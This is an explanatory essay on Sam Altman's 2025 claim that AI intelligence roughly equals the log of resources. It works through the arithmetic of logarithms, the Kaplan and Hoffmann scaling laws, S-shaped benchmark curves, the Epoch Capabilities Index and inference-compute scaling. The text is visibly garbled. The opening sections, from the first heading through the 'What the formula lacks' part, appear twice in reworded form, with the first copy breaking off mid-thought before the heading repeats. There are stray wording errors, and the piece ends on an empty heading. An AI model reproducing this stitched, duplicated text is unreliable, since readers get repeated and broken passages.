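# Sam Altman's 2025 claim that AI intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources

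## What did Altman claim, and what does "the log of the resources" mean?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On 9 February 2025 he published *Three Observations*, a short essay about how artificial intelligence would affect the economy and ordinary life, on his personal blog. In its best-known sentence, he wrote that the intelligence of an AI model "roughly equals the log of ...". Taken at face value, this means that each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor.

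The essay opens with OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and loosely described it as a system that can handle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. He then made three observations about "the economics of AI" and described the consequences he expected, such as software agents that work like junior colleagues and a balance of power between capital and labour that "could easily get messed up". The essay cites no papers and contains no data apart from one comparison of prices. Altman raises money for AI and wrote the essay to persuade the public, so it would be unfair to read it as a technical result. However, the first observation is a quantitative claim that he based on technical results.

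Altman said the resources are "chiefly training compute, data, and inference compute". He wrote that it appears one can spend "arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains", and that the scaling laws predicting this are "accurate over many orders of magnitude" (factors of ten). His second observation was that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. His third was that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

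### The terms

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training compute is used to make a model. For a long time, most of it went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Inference compute is used to run the finished model. A developer can use more of it on a single question by letting the model reason for longer or by running many copies at once.

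Loss is a model's average error in predicting text that the developer kept out of training. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the lower the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, the higher its loss. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a loss of one bit per word. At one quarter, the loss would be two bits.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss, or some other score, from compute, data or model size. OpenAI researchers published the best-known early ones for language models in 2020, and a DeepMind team revised them in 2022. Those laws predict loss, and linking loss to "intelligence" takes a further step. In an OpenAI video about training GPT-4.5, excerpted and annotated in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, a staff member named two defining features of the GPT approach: researchers can predict the loss,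 and lower loss "magically" brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". Unlike predicting the loss, which is engineering, the link to intelligence is an impression, though many people who work with the models share it.

### The arithmetic

The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of ten that produces it: the log of 100 is 2, the log of 1,000 is 3. Its useful property is that it turns multiplication into addition. Write I for intelligence and R for resources, and Altman's claim becomes

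I = a + b·log10(R)

where b is the amount of intelligence that a tenfold increase in resources buys, and a fixes the starting level. The pseudonymous blogger just a tourist, in *Intelligence = log(Compute)*, writes it the same way. Altman's sentence has neither constant, but it needs them. If intelligence literally equalled the log of compute, then counting in trillions of FLOP instead of single FLOP would knock 12 points off every model in the world. "Roughly equals" has to mean something like "rises in step with".

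Suppose for simplicity that R is training compute alone, and that a developer has a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Ten times as much compute adds b to intelligence, and a hundred times as much adds 2b. Doubling the compute adds only about 0.3b, because the log of 2 is about 0.3, and a 10% increase adds about 0.04b. Each further increase of the same size also adds less. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP takes an extra 9×10^25 FLOP and adds b, while another 9×10^25 FLOP after that adds 0.28b.

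None of this prevents steady progress, provided the resources keep multiplying. If R grows fourfold every year, intelligence rises by 0.6b every year, in a straight line:

| Year | Resources (start = 1) | Intelligence above the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.6b |
| 2 | 16 | 1.2b |
| 3 | 64 | 1.8b |
| 4 | 256 | 2.4b |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.0b |

Fourfold annual growth is realistic. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2020, as "just a tourist" reports. With fivefold growth, the line is a little steeper, rising 0.7b a year.

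OpenAI's version numbers were also a logarithm of resources, with b equal to one half. A staff member explained in the GPT-4.5 video that, by company convention, each whole GPT number stood for a hundredfold increase. Half a number therefore stood for a tenfold increase, and the team described GPT-4.5 as another tenfold jump. The convention doesn't show whether the gain in intelligence from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was as large as the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

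### Two ways to misread it

The logarithm is easy to get backwards. Two days after the essay appeared, Clark (2025), in *OpenAI CEO*, told a mailing list that on Altman's account "a small increase in computer power leads to a big increase in intelligence". That describes an exponential, which is the inverse of a logarithm. Other members objected the same day. Russell Standish pointed out that under a logarithmic relation, computing power must grow exponentially for intelligence to grow linearly, and thought that something in the statement made no sense. Brent Meeker said that a big increase in compute gives a small increase in intelligence. Clark conceded that he had garbled the quotation. Meeker's version is much more accurate, although "small" assumes something about b that Altman never stated.

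The other misreading is that intelligence is proportional to resources, so that ten times the money makes a model ten times as intelligent. In the formula, ten times the money adds b to intelligence, whatever the starting point, and "ten times as intelligent" has no meaning until someone defines a zero point for measuring intelligence. *Can bigger-is-better 'scaling laws' keep AI improving forever* gives the usual and correct interpretation, that steady improvement takes exponentially increasing scale.

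Soon after Altman's essay, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that if intelligence is the log of compute, then whoever can do lots of compute is a big winner (quoted by just a tourist). The logarithm alone suggests the opposite, since a company with twice its rival's compute would be only 0.3b ahead, which may be hardly noticeable. Nadella's conclusion also requires the third observation, that small differences in intelligence are worth a great deal.

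### What the formula lacks

Altman offered no measure of intelligence, and the shape of a curve depends on the scale of its vertical axis. If a score rises with the log of compute, its square or exponential ranks the models in the same order but does not rise logarithmically. Unless there is an independent reason to prefer one scale, whether intelligence grows with the log of resources depends partly on which scale is chosen.

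He gave no value for b either, and b determines how much intelligence a tenfold increase in resources adds. His observation is compatible with a gain as large as the difference between a schoolchild and a professor, or with one too small for most users to notice.

R has to stand for training compute, data and inference compute at once. Altman gave no rule for combining them, and different rules give different answers. Suppose R is total spending, with 90 units on training and 10 on inference. Multiplying the inference budget by ten raises the total from 100 to 190, and intelligence rises by 0.28b. If each resource instead has its own logarithmic term, the same change brings the full gain from a tenfold increase in inference, however small inference's share of the budget was. The resources also overlap, since training on more text takes more compute. The word "run" is ambiguous too. A model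 that answers a billion easy questions uses a vast amount of inference compute without becoming more intelligent, so the relevant quantity must be compute per problem. That quantity has become more important, and the notes to Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, an October 2026 interview, list among its topics why test-time compute (another name for inference compute) "unlocks massive agent swarms".

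What seems to me the most awkward omission shows up in the essay's own second observation.

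## What did Altman claim, and what does "the log of the resources" mean?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On 9 February 2025 he published a short essay on his personal blog, *Three Observations*, about what artificial intelligence would do to the economy and to ordinary life. In its best-known sentence, he wrote that the intelligence of an AI model "roughly equals the log of ...". Taken at face value, this means that each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor.

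The essay opens with OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. Altman calls AGI "a weakly defined term" and loosely describes it as a system that can handle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. He then makes three observations about "the economics of AI" and describes the consequences he expects, such as software agents that work like junior colleagues. He also warns that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". The essay cites no papers and contains no data apart from one comparison of prices. Altman raises money for AI and wrote the essay to persuade the public, so it would be unfair to read it as a technical result. Still, the first observation is a quantitative claim that he bases on technical results.

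Altman said the resources are "chiefly training compute, data, and inference compute". He added that it appears possible to spend "arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains", and that the scaling laws predicting this are "accurate over many orders of magnitude" (factors of ten). His second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. His third is that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

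### The terms

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training compute is the compute a developer uses to make a model. For a long time, most of it went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large amount of writing. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Inference compute is the compute used to run the finished model. A developer can use more of it on a single question by letting the model reason for longer or by running many copies at once.

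Loss is a model's average error in predicting text that the developer held out of training. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the lower the probability it gave to the word that came next, the higher its loss. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one half would have a loss of one bit per word, and one that always gave it a probability of one quarter would have a loss of two bits.

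A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss, or some other score, from compute, data or model size. OpenAI researchers published the best-known early ones for language models in 2020, and a DeepMind team revised them in 2022. Those laws predict loss, and linking loss to "intelligence" takes a further step. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* excerpts and annotates an OpenAI video about the training of GPT-4.5, in which a staff member named two defining features of the GPT approach: researchers can predict the loss, and lower loss "magically" brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". The link to intelligence is an impression, though many people who work with the models share it.

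### The arithmetic

The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of ten that produces it: the log of 100 is 2, the log of 1,000 is 3. Its useful property is that it turns multiplication into addition. Write I for intelligence and R for resources, and Altman's claim becomes

I = a + b·log10(R)

where b is the amount of intelligence that a tenfold increase in resources buys, and a fixes the starting level. The pseudonymous blogger just a tourist, in *Intelligence = log(Compute)*, writes it the same way. Altman's sentence has neither constant, but it needs them. If intelligence literally equalled the log of compute, then counting in trillions of FLOP instead of single FLOP would knock 12 points off every model in the world. "Roughly equals" has to mean something like "rises in step with".

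Suppose for simplicity that R is training compute alone, and that a developer has used 10^25 FLOP to train a model. Using ten times as much compute adds b to the model's intelligence, and using a hundred times as much adds 2b. Doubling the compute adds only 0.3b, because the log of 2 is about 0.3, and a 10% increase adds about 0.04b. Each equal increase in compute also adds less than the one before. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP takes an extra 9×10^25 FLOP and adds b, but a further 9×10^25 FLOP adds only about 0.28b.

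None of this prevents steady progress, provided the resources keep multiplying. If R grows fourfold every year, intelligence rises by 0.6b every year, in a straight line:

| Year | Resources (start = 1) | Intelligence above the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.6b |
| 2 | 16 | 1.2b |
| 3 | 64 | 1.8b |
| 4 | 256 | 2.4b |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.0b |

Fourfold growth a year is realistic. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models has grown four to five times a year since 2020, as just a tourist reports. At fivefold growth, the line is slightly steeper, rising 0.7b a year.

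OpenAI's version numbers worked on the same principle. A staff member explained in the GPT-4.5 video that, by the company's convention, each whole GPT number stood for a hundredfold increase. Half a number is then a factor of ten, and the team described GPT-4.5 as another tenfold jump. So the version numbers were a logarithm of resources, with b equal to one half. The convention doesn't show whether GPT-4 exceeded GPT-3 in intelligence by as much as GPT-3 exceeded GPT-2.

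### Two ways to misread it

It is easy to get the logarithm backwards. Two days after the essay appeared, Clark (2025), in *OpenAI CEO*, told a mailing list that on Altman's account "a small increase in computer power leads to a big increase in intelligence". That describes an exponential, which is the inverse of a logarithm. Other members objected the same day. Russell Standish replied that under a logarithmic relation, computing power must grow exponentially for intelligence to grow linearly, and thought that something in the statement made no sense. Brent Meeker said that a big increase in compute gives a small increase in intelligence. Clark conceded that he had misquoted Altman. Meeker's version is much more accurate, although calling the increase "small" assumes something about b that Altman never specified.

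In the formula, ten times the money adds b to intelligence, whatever the starting point. The other misreading is that intelligence is proportional to resources, so ten times the money makes a model ten times as intelligent. "Ten times as intelligent" has no meaning until someone fixes a zero for the scale. *Can bigger-is-better 'scaling laws' keep AI improving forever* gives the usual and correct interpretation, that steady improvement takes exponentially increasing scale.

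The logarithm by itself implies that a large advantage in compute gives only a small lead in intelligence. A company with twice its rival's compute would be 0.3b ahead, which may be hardly noticeable. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, remarked on a podcast soon after the essay that if intelligence is the log of compute, then whoever can do lots of compute is a big winner (quoted by just a tourist). That conclusion also requires Altman's third observation, that small differences in intelligence are worth a great deal.

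### What the formula lacks

Altman offered no measure of intelligence, and the shape of a curve depends on the scale of its vertical axis. If a score rises with the log of compute, the exponential of that score ranks the models in the same order, but its relation to compute is no longer logarithmic. Unless there is some independent reason to prefer one scale, the claim that intelligence is the log of resources partly reflects a choice of scale.

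He also gave no value for b, which determines how much intelligence a tenfold increase in resources adds. His observation is compatible with a gain as large as the difference between a schoolchild and a professor, or as small as the difference between two models that most users can't tell apart.

R has to stand for training compute, data and inference compute at once. Altman supplied no rule for combining them, and different rules give different answers. Suppose R is total spending, with 90 units on training and 10 on inference. Multiplying the inference budget by ten raises the total from 100 to 190, and intelligence rises by 0.28b. If each resource instead has its own logarithmic term, the same change raises the inference term by a full tenfold step, however small inference was in the budget. The resources also overlap, since training on more text takes more compute. "Run" is ambiguous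 too. A model that answers a billion easy questions uses a vast amount of inference compute but is no cleverer for it, so the relevant quantity must be compute per problem. That quantity can now include the compute used by many models working on the same problem. The notes to Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, an interview of October 2026, list among its topics why test-time compute (another name for inference compute) "unlocks massive agent swarms".

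The most awkward omission from R shows up in the essay's second observation, which is about falling prices. If resources alone determined intelligence, a given level would always need the same R, and its price could fall only as fast as compute got cheaper. Altman put Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips, at a doubling every 18 months. In his example, the price per token (a word or part of one) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, a period of roughly 18 months. Cheaper chips might explain a factor of two. The rest must have come from better methods, leaner models or lower profit margins, none of which R includes.

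### What Altman said before and since

Altman made a looser version of the claim in his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*. He wrote that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, "got predictably better with scale", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts Intelligence Age will bring next leap*. He added that more compute and data make AI better at helping people with hard problems "to a shocking degree of precision", as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon*. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) judged the essay enthusiastic but short on specifics. In these lines, Altman claimed that AI improves predictably with more resources, but he did not mention a logarithm.

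OpenAI's charts had one, though. When the company released o1, its first reasoning model, that same month, it plotted the model's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, against training compute and against test-time (inference) compute, both on logarithmic axes. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* reproduces both charts. They may have led Altman to include inference compute among the resources, but they cover only one model and one exam, and accuracy can't exceed 100%.

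Altman's emphasis varied after February 2025. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) credited "hard-won" scientific insights for systems such as GPT-4 and described technological progress as exponential, "one smooth curve". That September he set out a plan for a factory able to produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. Under the formula, adding a fixed amount each week would bring smaller and smaller gains. If chip efficiency stayed constant, the factory's second year would double the total it had built and add 0.3b, while its tenth year would add less than 0.05b.

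Altman has also put a limit on "arbitrary amounts of money". In a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview from autumn 2025, Ben Horowitz suggested that Altman saw no limit to the build-out. "There's totally a limit," Altman replied, and pointed to global GDP, though he placed the limit very far from current spending. The distance is smaller than it sounds on a logarithmic scale. World output is around $100 trillion a year, which is five factors of ten more than the cost of a billion-dollar model, or 5b at constant prices.

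In March 2026 Altman said he would bet that a new architecture remains to be found, as big a gain as the transformer (the network design behind current language models) was over its predecessor. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as a retreat. Altman did retreat from the idea that scale alone is enough for AGI, if he ever held it without qualification. But his bet doesn't contradict the first observation, since a better architecture would change a or b and could leave the relationship logarithmic. He hasn't given up on scale either. He told an audience at Stanford that betting against it "feels quite misguided to me", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. In the same talk he said that language models surpass people in some areas and "seem much worse than people" at very long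 tasks that need good judgement. A single number I can't easily express such uneven abilities.

Altman's first observation therefore contains four claims, and evidence can tell for one of them while telling against another:

1. The curve has a particular shape. Each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount, over many factors of ten. Gains that shrink or grow from one tenfold step to the next would count against this.
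2. Resources are the cause. Models improve because developers spend more compute and data on them, and not mainly because developers find better methods in the meantime.
3. The gains have no limit short of the money. More spending keeps buying more intelligence, with no plateau and no shortage of data or anything else that money can't fix.
4. Intelligence has a scale on which equal steps mean something. Without one, "adds the same amount" has no definite content, and the shape of the curve depends on whichever test the person drawing it happened to choose.

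## Do the measured scaling curves follow a logarithm?

The scaling laws that Altman called accurate over many orders of magnitude are power laws, not logarithms. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, whereas under a logarithm it subtracts the same amount. A power law is a straight line on a graph when both axes are logarithmic, while a logarithm is straight when only the compute axis is. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the laws as a power-law curve that is straight on a log-log plot.

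### The two founding laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their models ranged from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 1.5 billion, and their training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When a developer spends the compute well and has enough data, they found, the loss follows

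L = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and on how the text divides into tokens. They measured loss in nats, a unit worth about 1.44 bits. Ten to the power −0.05 is 0.891, so a tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. The relation held over eight factors of ten in compute. They fitted similar laws for model size, with an exponent of 0.076, and for data, with an exponent of 0.095. The lines showed no sign of bending at the top of the range, but the team noted that they would have to level off eventually, because language contains some unpredictability that no model can remove.

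Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that unpredictability into the formula. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, A is 406.4 and B is 410.7. E, at 1.69, is the floor: the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training text.

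Training compute is roughly 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan's team had advised making the model 5.5 times as large and using 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team advised increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

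As compute grows, the two penalties shrink at the same rate if the compute is split in the best way between model size and training text. Both fall as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about 30% of the loss above the floor.

### How firm are the constants?

Hoffmann's team thought the disagreement over allocation arose partly because Kaplan's team had used the same learning rate schedule for all its models, whatever the amount of data. The learning rate sets how large an adjustment a model makes at each training step. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets and traced the disagreement to three other causes: the computation used by the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and optimizer settings that need to change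 with scale. With those corrected, their results agreed closely with Hoffmann's law, and contrary to the Hoffmann team's explanation, careful decay of the learning rate was not essential.

The fitted numbers are less reliable. Weng calls fitting scaling laws in practice tricky, and later work supports this. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate Hoffmann's results by reconstructing part of the data, and found that the published formula fitted it poorly and had implausibly narrow confidence intervals. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined another of Hoffmann's methods, in which researchers fix a compute budget, train models of several sizes and fit a parabola to find the best size. The method gave biased answers even on artificial data with no noise. For Llama 3, the bias implied misallocating 6.5% of a 3.8×10^25 FLOP budget. Also, if every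 model in a study has the same ratio of text to parameters, many sets of constants fit the results about equally well.

These errors are small for someone planning the next training run, but they matter more for Altman's claim because small errors in an exponent or a floor compound over many factors of ten.

The supply of text is a larger difficulty. Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that researchers calibrated the standard laws on plentiful text that a model sees only once, and that Hoffmann's formula has structural limits outside that setting. The formula itself already implies a limit when text runs short. It gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94. If the developer kept the same 1.4 trillion tokens and enlarged the model indefinitely, the loss would never fall below 1.85, because the data penalty would not change. Spending on model size alone could therefore reduce the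 loss by at most 0.08.

### A power law beside a logarithm

The table starts from a loss of 3.0, which Kaplan's law gives for about 8×10^18 FLOP, and raises compute tenfold six times. In the logarithmic column, the loss falls at every step by the same amount as in the first step of Kaplan's law. The last column uses Hoffmann's floor and the exponent of 0.15. The two teams used different text and tokens, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

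| Tenfold steps | Logarithm | Power law without a floor (Kaplan) | Power law with a floor of 1.69 (Hoffmann) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.61 |
| 2 | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.34 |
| 3 | 2.02 | 2.12 | 2.14 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 1.89 | 2.01 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.69 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 1.04 | 1.50 | 1.85 |

After two steps, a hundredfold increase in compute, the logarithm and Kaplan's law differ by less than 2%. After six, the logarithm gives a loss of 1.04 and Kaplan's law gives 1.50. They start out close because the exponent is small. C^−0.05 equals e^(−0.05 ln C), and e^(−x) is close to 1 − x for small x, so over a short range the power law is close to 1 − 0.05 ln C, a logarithmic function. The two can't stay close, because the logarithmic column would fall below zero at the tenth step, and loss can't be negative.

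Kaplan's and Hoffmann's laws are also hard to tell apart for the first three steps. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a 2022 forum post, plotted both and found that they behave similarly within a certain range and very differently far beyond it. Kaplan's team expected their trend to fail at or before around 9×10^23 FLOP and a loss of about 1.7, roughly the fifth step in the table, because their laws for compute and data contradict each other there. They estimated that this location could be off by a factor of ten either way. Hoffmann's team then observed a slight bend in the measured curve, so projections from their smallest models differed from projections from their largest.

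If intelligence meant low loss, Altman's formula would overstate the gains from added resources. Under Hoffmann's law, the first tenfold step in the table lowers the loss by 0.39, but the sixth lowers it by only 0.07.

### A scale on which the claim is exact

There is a definition of intelligence that makes the formula exactly right. Hoffmann's law says that, with the best split of compute, the loss above the floor equals a constant K times C^−0.15. Take logarithms of both sides and change the sign:

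−log10(L − E) = −log10(K) + 0.15·log10(C)

If the left-hand side is intelligence, this is Altman's formula with b equal to 0.15. Every tenfold increase in compute raises the left-hand side by 0.15, however close the model already is to the floor.

The definition has some basis in a suggestion by Kaplan's team that the distance from the floor would be more meaningful than the loss itself, and that even a small decrease in it might bring a significant improvement in quality. Gopher and Chinchilla fit that idea. By Hoffmann's formula, their losses are 1.99 and 1.94, a difference of about 3%, which seems too small to matter. Their distances from the floor are 0.30 and 0.25, so Chinchilla had nearly a fifth less left to learn, and its exam results were clearly better. But one pair of models doesn't establish that equal steps in −log10(L − E) are equal steps in ability.

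The definition also needs the right value of E, which nobody can observe directly. If E is really 1.69 but a researcher estimates it at 1.60, the losses in the table's last column seem to show shrinking returns, with the gain per tenfold step falling from 0.14 to 0.10. If the estimate is 1.75, the same losses seem to show growing returns, with the gain rising from 0.16 to 0.23. An error of less than 0.1 nats in either direction can therefore change the conclusion about the curve's shape.

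Theory gives some reason to expect a power law. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* derives one from how language models store information. A model has to represent many more features than its layers have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and the resulting error is inversely proportional to the width of the layers. Extra layers reduce error mainly by averaging. With the contribution from training included, the derivation gives a compute exponent of about 1/6, close to the 0.15 implied by Hoffmann's fit.

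However, better designs may change the exponent. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Wilson, 2026) reports that enlarging a model during training makes its loss fall faster as compute increases. A 7.4-billion-parameter model built this way matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about a twentieth of the compute, and the advantage increased with scale. In Altman's formula, such a design would raise b, whereas an ordinary efficiency gain would raise only a. Wilson's models are far smaller than the leading ones, so we can still only extrapolate whether the steeper slope lasts.

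### Test scores and their ceilings

People usually judge models by test scores, and a percentage can't rise with the log of compute for long, because it stops at 100. A very weak model gets almost everything wrong and a very strong one almost everything right, so the score traces an S-shape between the two. The usual formula for the S is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the model's capability minus the difficulty of the test. Here is what happens on two tests when capability rises in equal steps:

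| Capability | Score on an easier test (difficulty 0) | Score on a harder test (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

By the third row, the models had barely begun to improve on the harder test, but the easier test alone would suggest that their progress nearly stopped after that.

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, seems to make this mistake. The essay plots accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, against training compute and fits an S-curve that levels off near 95%. On that curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points at 10^25 FLOP, 3 points at 10^26 and less than 1 point beyond 10^27. Shukla infers that there may be "an intrinsic limit to scaling-only approaches". But every S-curve levels off, and steadily improving models would produce a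 curve that levels off near the top of an exam. The fit is also weak because Shukla anchored it on two models, which aren't enough to determine where the curve levels off. The essay also treats 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in Hoffmann's formula it is the exponent for model size. With 0.34, a tenfold increase in compute would remove 54% of the loss above the floor instead of 30%, so a curve built on it flattens too early.

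Altman's phrase "continuous and predictable gains" describes loss much better than it describes scores on the average test, and ceilings are only part of the reason. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes with scale and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

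### Removing the ceiling

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to recover the capability column of the table above from the scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, starting from the equation

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is now a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The team took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and let a program find the values of C, D and α that best reproduced them. No model has to take every test. If one group of models took an easy benchmark and another took a hard one, the models that took both tie the two together. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the team gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then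 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index uses the same approach with rescaled numbers.

Capability on this scale has no upper limit, so a logarithm at least could fit it. Ho and colleagues relate it to training compute F by

C = k·ln(F) + c

where c rises as methods improve. To estimate k they needed models that differed in compute and in little else, and they used three families from Meta. They got 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, a figure they distrust and can't explain. A tenfold increase in compute adds 2.3 times k, or 0.41 and 0.46 in the first two families. This is the nearest thing to a measured value for Altman's b. It is about two fifths of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so on these figures compute alone would need to grow by a factor of roughly 200 to 340 to cover the whole distance.

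But the logarithm in that equation is an assumption. The team drew straight lines through four models per family. The LLaMA 2 models range from 7 to 70 billion parameters and were trained on the same amount of text, so their compute differs by only a factor of ten, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over that range. The team also chose an S-curve to relate capability to scores, partly because benchmark scores tend to follow one as compute grows. If scores follow an S-curve in log compute, and capability is calculated by undoing that S-curve, capability will rise in a straight line with log compute more or less by construction.

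The fitting program had no information about compute, so the capabilities it estimated might not have followed a logarithm. When the team plotted them against log compute for all the models, they saw roughly a straight line. But the models with more compute were mostly newer and also had better methods, so the line combines the effects of compute and better methods. The team says better methods may also change k, but they didn't have the data to check. If k does change, a tenfold increase in compute would raise capability by different amounts at 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP.

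### Reinforcement learning and inference

Altman's formula also covers the compute used to run a model, and by 2025 developers were spending heavily on reinforcement learning too. The early public evidence of how performance scales with each was a pair of charts OpenAI published for o1. Both charts plot exam scores, which can't exceed 100%.

For reinforcement learning, later evidence again suggests a power law. AIMultiple's *LLM Scaling Laws* describes a 2026 paper by Zhang, Yin and others, who trained models of several sizes and found that a power law in compute and data predicts the test loss for both base models and models already tuned to follow instructions. If so, reinforcement learning, like pretraining, is nearly logarithmic over a short range, with smaller gains at each further step.

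A separate logarithmic law applies to inference compute. The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let a model attempt a problem many times. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* report that Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems a model solves at least once rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

Success on a single problem, however, does not grow logarithmically. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which stays near zero until n approaches 1/p and then climbs quickly towards one. The logarithm can come from the mixture of problems. Suppose a fifth of the problems on a test have a success rate of one in 10, a fifth one in 100, and so on down to one in 100,000. With one attempt per problem, the model solves 2% of them. With 10 attempts it solves 15%, and further tenfold increases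 raise this to 35%, 55%, 75% and 93%, as the model begins to solve each harder fifth. If the problems were all about equally hard, the same model's score would jump suddenly, so the straight line depends at least as much on the test's mix of problems as on the model.

Solving a problem in one of many attempts also helps a user only if the system can pick out the correct answer. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, a review of such studies, notes that many of them count a problem as solved if any of 100 answers is correct, whereas a user receives one answer. Emadi adds that a given procedure can get worse with more agents or more searching, even though a better use of the same compute might exist.

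Choosing the right answer is much less of a problem in mathematics with computer-checked proofs, since the checker rejects bad ones. Mathematics is also where the largest spending on a single question has produced a result. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier noted that returns to inference are also logarithmic. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum post, replied that a $100,000 query might cross a threshold that a $100 query can't, and solve an open research problem.

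The run shows that a very large budget can be worth having, but one success at one budget can't show the shape of a curve. The 10,000 agents may have been barely enough, or ten times more than the problem needed. Finding the shape would require knowing how often 1,000 agents, or 100, would have found the proof in the same time.

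## Have the gains continued, and did resources produce them?

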